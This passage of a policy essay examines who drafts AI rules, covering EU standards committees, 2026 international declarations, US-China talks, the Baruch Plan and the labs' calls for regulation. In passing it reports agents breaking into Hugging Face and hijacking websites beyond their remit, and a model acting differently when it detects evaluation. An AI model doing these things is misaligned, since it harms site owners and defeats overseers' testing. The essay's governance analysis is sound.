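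The Code of Practice suggests a way round that objection. Its chairs heard from the providers in workshops without letting them write the text. JTC 21 could likewise have companies' experts explain what is technically possible while other members drafted the standards. It would need to find enough qualified drafters and pay them, because writing standards takes years.

JTC 21 has some protection against one-sided drafting. A small-business organisation convenes the working group on risk management, and the European trade union confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. The EU also gives grants to the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests in standard-setting. The consumer organisation receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work.

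The Commission also checks the content. Its officials attend meetings without a vote, and in February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed all the draft standards and found several problems. Large technology companies have promoted existing international standards, which would spare them from following separate European ones. The Commission examined an international standard on managing AI within an organisation and ruled that it could not serve as the quality standard under the Act because it uses a different concept of risk. Outside approval worked as intended in this case, before the standard had any legal effect. But the European standards are late, and the longer companies wait for them, the more pressure the Commission will be under to accept what the committee delivers.

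Anjinho opened an inquiry into JTC 21 in September 2025. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, says the Commission replied in detail but important questions about transparency remain unresolved. The EU's highest court has ruled that the public has a right to see finished standards that form part of EU law, but it has not ruled on whether the public may also see meeting minutes and attendance lists. Until the public can see them, a company can follow the committee's rules and help write a standard for its own products without the public knowing that it took part.

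## States as drafters of international AI rules

Governments have stakes of their own when they negotiate international AI rules, and no authority above them can reject what they write, whereas the European Commission can refuse to recognise a technical standard and a parliament can reject a bill. A state can stay out of a treaty it dislikes, and the International Court of Justice can rule only on disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. An international AI rule will therefore be impartial only if the governments that write it make it so.

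The United States hosts most of the leading labs and wants them to stay ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called their lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China trails, but Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks it is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

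Governments that buy military AI also have a reason to keep it outside the rules, and they have mostly succeeded. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first international treaty on AI, leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt national security work. The need for secrecy is a reasonable argument for these exemptions, but few delegations have any reason to object to them, just as no large lab objects to a clause that suits all large labs.

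Uppsala University (2026), summarizing a policy memo, describes an awkward choice for mid-sized economies without a leading lab. They can adopt foreign systems and risk another state restricting the service or withholding the best models, or they can adopt less and risk falling irreversibly behind. The memo's third option is to pool their computing power, energy, talent and data and build frontier models together. This would change their interests as drafters, because a government that now wants inspectors inside other countries' labs would have its own lab to protect.

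### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up in return for international control of atomic energy. A group of consultants under David Lilienthal, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had worked out the idea that spring. They doubted that inspectors alone could catch a state secretly diverting material from its own plants, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material.

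Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He added penalties that no country could veto and asked for "dominion" over uranium instead of ownership of the mines. Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin write in *American Prometheus* (2005) that Baruch and one of his advisers had a stake in a mining company with uranium interests, so a private interest may have influenced the text as well as a national one. Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later with a plan that put the steps in nearly the opposite order.

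| Order | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A treaty creates the authority and penalties that nobody can veto | A treaty bans making or using atomic weapons |
| 2 | The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them | Every state destroys its atomic weapons within three months |
| 3 | The authority takes over dangerous plants, and its inspections begin to work | Each state passes its own laws against violations within six months |
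| 4 | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and hands over its remaining technical knowledge | Committees work out how to share science and check compliance |

The Soviet Union objected that the United States would keep its bombs, and could build more, until controls were working to its satisfaction. Baruch gave no date for giving up the bombs. In the meantime, foreign inspectors would learn where Soviet mines and factories were. Soviet diplomats also expected America's allies to outvote them in any body without a veto.

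The Americans objected that Gromyko's plan would make them destroy their weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. They were right to worry, since Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb with the help of stolen American designs. But the United States did little to reassure Moscow when it tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks.

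On 30 December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. In 1948 Soviet diplomats suggested that a ban and a system of controls take effect at the same time, but Western governments considered the proposed controls too weak. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

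A better order of steps might not have saved the talks. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows that in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

### Who has to move first

A similar dispute can arise whenever one state is ahead. The leader wants inspection before it gives anything up, because it has the most to lose from a hidden violation. The follower wants equality first, because an agreement that collapsed halfway would leave it behind and exposed.

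Suppose a completed agreement is worth 10 to each side and no agreement is worth 4, but a side that moves first gets 0 if the other then fails to do its part. If each side thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will keep its word, moving first is worth only 3, so both refuse, even though both would be far better off with the agreement. Each would need to think the chance was above 40 per cent before moving first was worthwhile.

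If the two sides divide the agreement into ten equal exchanges and stop at the first violation, the side that moves first risks only 0.4 in each exchange instead of 4. It still stands to gain 6 from completing all ten, so it should begin if it sees even a 7 per cent chance that the other side is honest.

This works only if each side can detect a violation before the next exchange and the steps are reversible. Soviet leaders, for example, couldn't have made their mines and factories secret again after an inspection. Violations are harder to detect with AI, because anyone can copy a trained model in minutes and store it almost anywhere. Large data centres are much easier to find, so an agreement would probably have to start with them.

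Neither the United States nor China has a monopoly in AI, though China is still some months behind. An immediate common limit on how powerful models can be would tend to preserve that gap, so China has a reason to ask for advanced chips before agreeing to one. The United States has a reason to demand access to Chinese data centres before it slows its own labs. Both governments ought to favour an even-handed rule because they can't be sure who will lead in ten years, but they are competing over the next few years.

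The United States is not offering equality first. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

### Keeping the facts apart from the bargaining

A government that suspects a rival of exaggerating a danger has a good excuse to reject any rule meant to prevent that danger. Governments can reduce this problem by asking scientists to assess the evidence before negotiations start, but the governments then have to agree on who chooses the scientists and who may edit their assessment.

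| | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Governments elect a bureau, which picks authors from nominees | The British government chose the chair, who leads independent writers; governments nominate advisers | The UN Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them |
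| Who can alter the text | Governments, line by line, in the summary; authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters | The chair and writers; advisers can only comment | The panel's members |
| Known interference | Governments removed charts and most of one section in 2014 | None with the text; the United States reportedly declined to back the 2026 edition | None with the text; the United States voted against the appointments |

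The IPCC gives governments the most control. Scientists write chapters that run to thousands of pages, then delegates from member states revise the short summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. In April 2014, at a session on ways to cut emissions, delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Some developing countries feared that richer ones would use the charts against them in the coming climate talks. The economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had deleted almost 75 per cent of the text on that subject.

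The deleted material stayed in the full report, so anyone could compare the two and see what governments had found uncomfortable. Governments can also influence the panel through appointments. In 2001, an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House whether it could have the panel's chair, Robert Watson, replaced. The United States backed another candidate the following year, and Watson lost.

Governments don't always stand by findings they have approved line by line, although the approval is supposed to commit them. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the same report.

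The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, gives governments much less power. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominate an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide the final text. TIME reported in February 2026 that the United States had commented on drafts of the second edition and then declined to back the final version. The US decision did not change the text, but it made the report easier for American officials to ignore.

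The report's independence from governments also makes the choice of chair more important. Bengio, the chair, also helped write the EU Code and advises the Canadian government, so several supposedly separate texts depend partly on one scientist's judgement. He has long warned about AI, which gives sceptical governments an easy objection, whether or not his views have affected the report.

The UN panel spreads influence more widely. Under the General Assembly's 2025 resolution, no more than two of its 40 members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. One member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. Her single seat gives her little voting power, but she may know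 more about frontier models than most of her colleagues. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, has also encouraged outside experts from the labs to engage with the panel.

The panel has already shown that it can work quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and by 21 September the panel had published a brief on the loss of human control that discussed the break-in. The brief recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, including limits on agents' tools and a way to cut agents off. An IPCC assessment, by comparison, takes more than five years. If every government had been able to object to every line of the brief, the American and Chinese delegations might have delayed it by arguing over how to describe an American company's failure.

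### What governments agreed in late 2026

| Text | Who drafted or launched it | Who was absent | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 21 September | Finland and Norway | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | No |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, late September | The two governments | Every other country | Neither side has announced binding terms |
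| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Drafters unnamed; nine governments and nine companies signed | United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI | No |
| Australia's planned law, 10 November | The Australian government, after advice from a parliamentary committee | Other countries, whose labs it would cover | Yes, if Parliament passes it |
| Ditchley principles, 4 December | Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others, with a British charity | No full list of participants announced | No |
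| G20 agreement, planned for November 2027 | Britain will lead the talks | Most countries are not G20 members | Undecided |

The September statement calls for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when models reach certain levels of capability. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21 countries and the Commission.

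Few of the signatories host a company near the frontier, so mandatory testing would burden them little and give them information they now lack. They also asked for all regions to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. These requests suit the signatories, but the signatories could justify them to almost anyone. The statement's weakness is that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the signatories at the launch, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The United States and China have authority over nearly all the labs in question.

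Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency began work in 1957, after the Baruch Plan failed, and its main inspection duties come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise never to build any. The five recognised nuclear powers promised only to negotiate towards disarmament, and all five still have their weapons. The treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states much lower than it would otherwise be. But it also shows why a country behind in AI might refuse to be inspected first, since an AI agency built the same way could end up inspecting newcomers while the leading labs carried on with their work.

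### When companies sign too

Seven weeks after the September statement, five of the governments behind it (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) joined companies in signing the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In September the five wanted "mandatory pre-deployment testing". In the declaration, developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A lab could read these qualifications as permission to continue as before.

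The change fits the interests of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which all signed. It doesn't prove they asked for it, because France, Japan and Britain had also joined, and governments may have preferred softer wording themselves. The two texts also differ in purpose, since the September one set out governments' demands of companies that had promised nothing, and the Paris one contained promises by the companies themselves.

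Some of those promises go further than the September text. Developers promised to have ways of shutting models down, even during training and internal use, and the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. Governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels. The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise, which has little effect in a country whose authorities have set none.

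The shutdown duty covers only operations within a developer's control, so it excludes copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. This limit suits Mistral and Black Forest Labs, two signatories that publish such models, but it is also reasonable because they could not recall those copies.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Before his September summit with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two leaders then set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House used Trump's term "super intelligence" and said both leaders had adopted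 it. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Neither the United States nor China has announced a definition of an incident, and the definition matters. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. The United States has no federal reporting law, so American officials could learn of some incidents only if a state law applied or a lab chose to tell them.

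Each government would like to hear about the other's failures without revealing much about its own. An incident report can show what a model can do, which is another reason to set the reporting threshold high. Still, the channel is a small, reciprocal step that needs little trust, and a country that did not report a serious incident would risk the other mistaking the incident for a deliberate attack.

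A channel between two governments gives third countries no warning. Australia, for example, was the country that most needed to know when OpenAI's agents infiltrated the Australian health website.

Before the November meeting, Bessent described its aims as cooperating on risk while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in decisions on major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a vaguer account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reports Xi saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control, without mentioning military operations.

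Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise has no agreed text, so each government can decide for itself what counts as "major". Neither has offered to let the other check its compliance. Such an agreement commits both sides to very little, which may be why they could reach it while the United States was tightening its chip controls.

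### Australia's own rules

Australia has decided to legislate without waiting for a treaty. The law it announced on 10 November would apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate there. Piper Alderman explains that each of the six planned duties matches a recommendation that a parliamentary committee sent the prime minister on 12 October. The duties include security controls, independent evaluation and rapid notice of incidents. The prime minister's department led a separate review of the Medicare incident, and the government accepted its 18 recommendations.

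The committee also recommended limiting how regulators could use information against a lab that had volunteered it, but the announcement left this protection out. The limit would benefit labs, and it might also benefit the public, because a company that fears a fine has less reason to admit a near miss. The government has agreed to explore the idea.

Nearly everything that could bias the law is still undecided, including how it will define a frontier developer and an "incident", and how large the penalties will be. The labs will have the most detailed answers when the government consults on these questions. Australia also stands to gain by pleasing them. The committee noted that companies see the country's copyright arrangements as an obstacle to training models there, and asked the government to examine the problem.

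A lab could avoid the law by keeping its models out of Australia, which has about 28 million people. A threat to do this would be much weaker if other signatories of the September statement adopted the same duties, which they could do without American or Chinese consent.

### Britain, the G20 and the Ditchley principles

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has chosen the G20 for his planned AI agreement. The group includes both the United States and China, while neither the September statement nor the Paris Declaration brought in both. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block the text.

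Britain presents itself as an honest broker, and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Associated Press that it has an independence the two leading powers lack. But Google DeepMind is based in London, and Britain has its own evaluator, the AI Security Institute, to support. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή*, the institute told MPs in September that Anthropic had not given it Mythos 5.1 to test before release, and that no other safety agency outside the United States had received the model either. Britain would therefore benefit from a rule that guarantees access for foreign evaluators, as would every other country with competent evaluators, and the people those evaluators protect.

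Britain has also encouraged a text that companies helped write. On 17 September King Charles hosted executives from Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Dumfries House in Scotland. Qazinform's *King Charles calls for international cooperation on AI safety* (2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also attended, along with an adviser to the Vatican and the chair of China's expert committee on AI governance.

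The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that promotes relations between Europe and the United States, then arranged confidential discussions. On 4 December it published ten principles, which LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* calls the Dumfries House Principles. The four companies and others helped develop them, according to Boursorama's *Le roi Charles dévoile des principes d'IA "centrés sur l'humain"*, a Reuters report in French.

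Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", humans should always stay in control, and people should share the benefits and burdens fairly. These principles are hard to object to, partly because they commit no company to a particular test, deadline or penalty. The foundation does not present them as regulation. The confidentiality of the discussions would matter less if an elected body had to approve the principles, or if the drafts showed what the participants had considered and dropped.

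Burnham attended the launch at Buckingham Palace. If British officials use the ten principles as the starting point for the G20 agreement, the labs will have helped write its first draft. A delegation that wanted to add mandatory testing would then need the consent of every other member, including the two governments that host nearly all the leading labs.

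## What procedure cannot correct

Any G20 member can block the planned AI agreement, however fairly Britain runs the talks, and a lab can refuse to sign a voluntary code. Even where a law binds every lab, somebody with a stake in it chose how to write it, the drafters got many of their facts from the labs, and fair-minded people disagree about how much risk to accept.

### Labs can refuse to join

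Suppose joining a voluntary scheme is worth 10 to a lab, because customers trust its members. A rule of strictness s costs the lab 2s, so it will join only if s is 5 or less. This limit is the participation constraint. If the government imposes a penalty of 6 for staying out, the lab will accept a rule that costs up to 16, which raises the ceiling to 8. (All the numbers are invented.)

Choosing a different chair or voting rule does not raise that ceiling. A neutral chair might stop the labs from settling on a rule of 3, but if she writes a rule of 6 with no penalty behind it, the labs will stay out. Labs also gain different amounts from joining. If joining is worth only 6 to a second lab, the chair must choose between a rule of 3 that covers both labs and a rule of 5 that covers one.

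How much a rule hurts a lab also depends on what rivals do. If a lab that holds back alone loses 3 for each unit of strictness instead of 2, because its rivals gain ground, it will accept a strictness of no more than about 3.3. Anthropic's plans show a similar gap. Amodei wants a law that makes labs wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable model to improve future ones, but Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days on its own, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Competition is an obvious reason for the shorter wait, though a first trial might be short for other reasons. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its own pause in September had a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether rivals followed comparable standards.

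A good procedure can still help indirectly, by making membership more valuable. If insurers trust an independent chair and so charge members less for cover, joining might be worth 14 instead of 10, and the ceiling would rise to 7. But this won't persuade a lab that expects to do well outside, as Meta presumably did when it refused to sign the EU Code. Amodei argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

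Only a government can penalize such a company. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This makes a federal law more likely, but President Trump could veto it.

### Interested people also choose the procedure

Legislators have interests too, and so does whoever appoints a chair or decides how many votes a text needs to pass. If a fair rule needs a fair procedure, then choosing that procedure fairly seems to need another fair procedure, and so on without end.

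Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that covers procedure as well as duties. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. There are good arguments for a single agency and a judge who hears both sides. But if the draft became law, Anthropic would have helped choose who could stop its models and what they would have to prove.

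The veil of uncertainty suggests that people who choose a procedure for many future decisions should be less sure whom it will favour than people who choose a single rule.

An invented example shows when labs have reason to choose a neutral chair. Suppose several labs can either elect a chair or let a court appoint a neutral one, and the chair will settle 20 clauses. On a clause that divides the labs, an elected chair is equally likely to favour or oppose any given lab. Compared with having a neutral chair, the lab gains 1 if the elected chair favours it and loses 2 if she opposes it, so it loses 0.5 on average. On a clause where all the labs want less oversight than the public does, every lab gains 1 from an elected chair.

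If n of the 20 clauses divide the labs, each lab can expect (20 − n) − 0.5n = 20 − 1.5n from electing the chair, so it will prefer the court only if n is at least 14. Uncertainty therefore helps when a body mostly decides which lab goes first or who gets scarce testing time, but it does little when the body mostly decides how much testing every lab must do, because each lab already knows which side it will be on.

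A country can also avoid the problem by using a procedure that predates the dispute. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US agencies to publish most proposed rules and consider public comments, and Congress could not have designed it to help or hurt AI labs. But old laws can fit new technology badly. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Congress did not write the export laws with AI labs in mind, but it let officials decide when to use them, and those officials had their own interests.

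Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead. This would not end the regress, because the labs would lobby over the agency's design. But deployers, small developers and safety groups would lobby too, and a procedure that all of them had fought over would probably be fairer than one that three labs chose.

### Drafters depend on what the labs tell them

Even drafters who correct for their known biases cannot account for facts they have never heard. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that company officials knew about it for weeks without disclosing it. A committee drafting a definition of "incident" during those weeks might have left out such a case, even if its members were neutral.

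The same dependence affects OpenAI's proposal to limit models partly by perplexity. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the company calculates its perplexity figures from internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

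Economists have a partial answer, which is to treat silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked this out in 1981. Suppose a lab is equally likely to have had 0, 5 or 10 near misses. If it publishes nothing, drafters will assume the average, 5, so a lab that had 0 will publish its record. Drafters will then assume an average of 7.5 for a silent lab, so a lab that had 5 will publish too, and only a lab that had 10 has a reason to stay silent. But this works only if drafters know that the lab has the information and they can check what it publishes. Drafters who had never heard of agents hijacking websites would have inferred nothing from OpenAI's silence.

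Compulsory access would let outsiders inspect the labs directly. Anthropic already grants some access voluntarily. Six METR researchers have had privileges similar to those of its employees since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law could require full access and punish evaluators who leak secrets.

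Access helps most when evaluators know what to look for, but whistleblower protection can bring out problems that nobody outside the lab thought to ask about. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Releasing such a model may not break any law, so protection should cover reports of danger as well as lawbreaking. Even then, employees who own shares in their lab would have a financial reason to keep quiet.

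**Public technical staff** can judge whether a lab's claims are plausible. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants. But governments can cut such staff when an industry seems safe. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that include fewer inspections.

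None of these measures can reveal what the lab doesn't know. According to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges in its share prospectus that Claude might change its behaviour when it detects or infers that someone is evaluating it. The company, its employees and a government inspector could all be honest and still misjudge how the model behaves outside a test.

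### Fair-minded people disagree about risk

Suppose nobody has a stake and everybody agrees on the facts. Delaying a model by six months would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent but also delay new medical treatments. The delay is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the accident would be more than 100 times as bad as the delay in treatment. One impartial person might say it would be 50 times as bad and another 500 times, and no test of the model could settle the question.

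People disagree in much the same way about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban it permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow it instead. He has an obvious stake, but someone who owned no shares in AI companies could agree with him because they wanted new medicines sooner or feared that an authoritarian state would get ahead.

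A vote would not necessarily produce a neutral answer either. Suppose 100 impartial citizens rank three policies.

| Citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ban | Slow down | Keep the present pace |
| 35 | Keep the present pace | Slow down | Ban |
| 25 | Slow down | Keep the present pace | Ban |

If the policy with the most first choices wins, the result is a ban. If the two leading policies go to a run-off, keeping the present pace beats a ban by 60 votes to 40. If the citizens compare the policies in pairs, slowing down wins, beating a ban by 60 to 40 and the present pace by 65 to 35. All three methods are defensible, so whoever chooses the method determines which policy wins.

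People can still accept a result they dislike if everyone had an equal say, as most voters do after losing an election. Impartial people would also agree to reject some rules, such as rule Z, under which the labs gained from having no oversight but outsiders lost more. More than one acceptable rule may remain after these are excluded.

Drafters can at least state their value judgement clearly enough for others to challenge it. In 1986 the NRC said that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. No engineer could prove that the figure was right, but critics could see it and argue for another. If a rule requires only "adequate" safeguards, readers can't tell how much risk its drafters chose to accept.

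### What interested drafters contribute

Excluding everyone with a stake removes expertise and may also weaken compliance, because companies may comply more willingly with rules they helped write. It also excludes some companies that want strict rules because a competitor's accident would hurt them.

The best example is the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) refers to INPO members' shared fear of an accident at any one plant. Every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO and pays dues. According to Ellis's *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), engineers from other companies help inspect each plant, and INPO gives the plant a numerical grade that affects its insurance costs. Rees describes meetings at which chief executives saw one another's grades.

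INPO asks for more than the legal minimum. Nieh told Camacho that its inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The companies also benefit financially from the safety work. Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns, and an INPO executive says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. The United States has not had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, so it is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves.

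Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run INPO, explained why other industries would struggle to copy it. Nuclear utilities shared a single crisis, served separate regions, used almost identical technology and had few trade secrets. Frontier labs compete for the same customers and guard their training methods closely. An unsafe reactor often shuts down and loses money, whereas a model that is hard to monitor may sell very well until something goes wrong.

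The labs do share a reputation, though. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" could do to the whole industry. Trout suggests a law that would lead the major developers to insure one another against catastrophes through a mutual, a customer-owned insurer. Each lab would then pay for part of its rivals' accidents, giving it a reason to care about their safety. Trout works for an AI insurance company, and he doesn't expect such a mutual to form without government intervention.

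New companies may not feel bound by a crisis they did not live through. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new reactors has joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Oklo, another of the nine, hopes to join, but an adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. INPO cannot legally compel them to join, whereas NRC rules bind every operator.

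After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a national commission recommended a safety body for oil drilling like the nuclear industry's INPO, but only as a supplement to government regulation, as Morse notes in *BP Deepwater Horizon*. The oil industry then placed its new safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobby group, whereas INPO does not lobby for the nuclear industry. A standards body for AI labs that also lobbied Congress would find it harder to publish evidence that its members' models were unsafe.

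### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies that want strict rules may want them for the wrong reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close. Politicians took money from the bootleggers and used the Baptists' moral argument as a respectable reason to vote for the laws.

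The two groups agreed on the ban, but companies with a commercial interest can also influence how a rule pursues its aim. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) describes such a case. In the 1970s, environmental groups and producers of high-sulphur coal from the eastern United States both supported a rule that in effect made new power plants install expensive equipment to remove sulphur from their smoke. Plants could often have cut pollution more cheaply by burning low-sulphur western coal, but eastern producers would have lost sales. The rule also gave power companies a reason to keep dirty old plants running.

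A rule can serve the public even when somebody profits from it. In Yandle's story, clean air was worth having, although a better rule could have achieved it at lower cost. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts of a proposal serve the public aim and which serve only the company.

### The labs' calls for regulation

OpenAI reversed its long resistance to binding regulation on 9 September 2026, when it called for mandatory national rules. Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI development three days later. On 30 November he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before new models help build their successors, and limits on capability that rise only as safeguards improve. Hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call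 for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb fixed costs that smaller developers cannot. The objection is sound in general but applies poorly to these proposals. Anthropic's published framework, as Baker Botts summarises it, would cover only developers of very large models that have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. OpenAI wants rules for only the handful of companies with the most powerful models and doesn't want those rules to restrict open models, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. A small start-up would have no obligations unless legislators later lowered the thresholds.

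A slower race might also suit whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for a slowdown. But the waiting period would also hurt the leader, because the lab with the best model has the most to gain from using it to build the next one.

Other parts of Amodei's plan more clearly favour American labs. He wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, end remote Chinese access to data centres, and restrict distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Distillation can produce a capable copy without the original's safeguards, so the public may benefit from restricting it. Anthropic would benefit too, because distillation lets competitors imitate its models cheaply.

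Amodei also rejects two concessions that one would expect a selfish lab to seek. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from liability, and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". But the draft bill that Anthropic had already shared would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the exceptions could matter more than the principle. The draft was early and private, and Anthropic may have changed its mind since.

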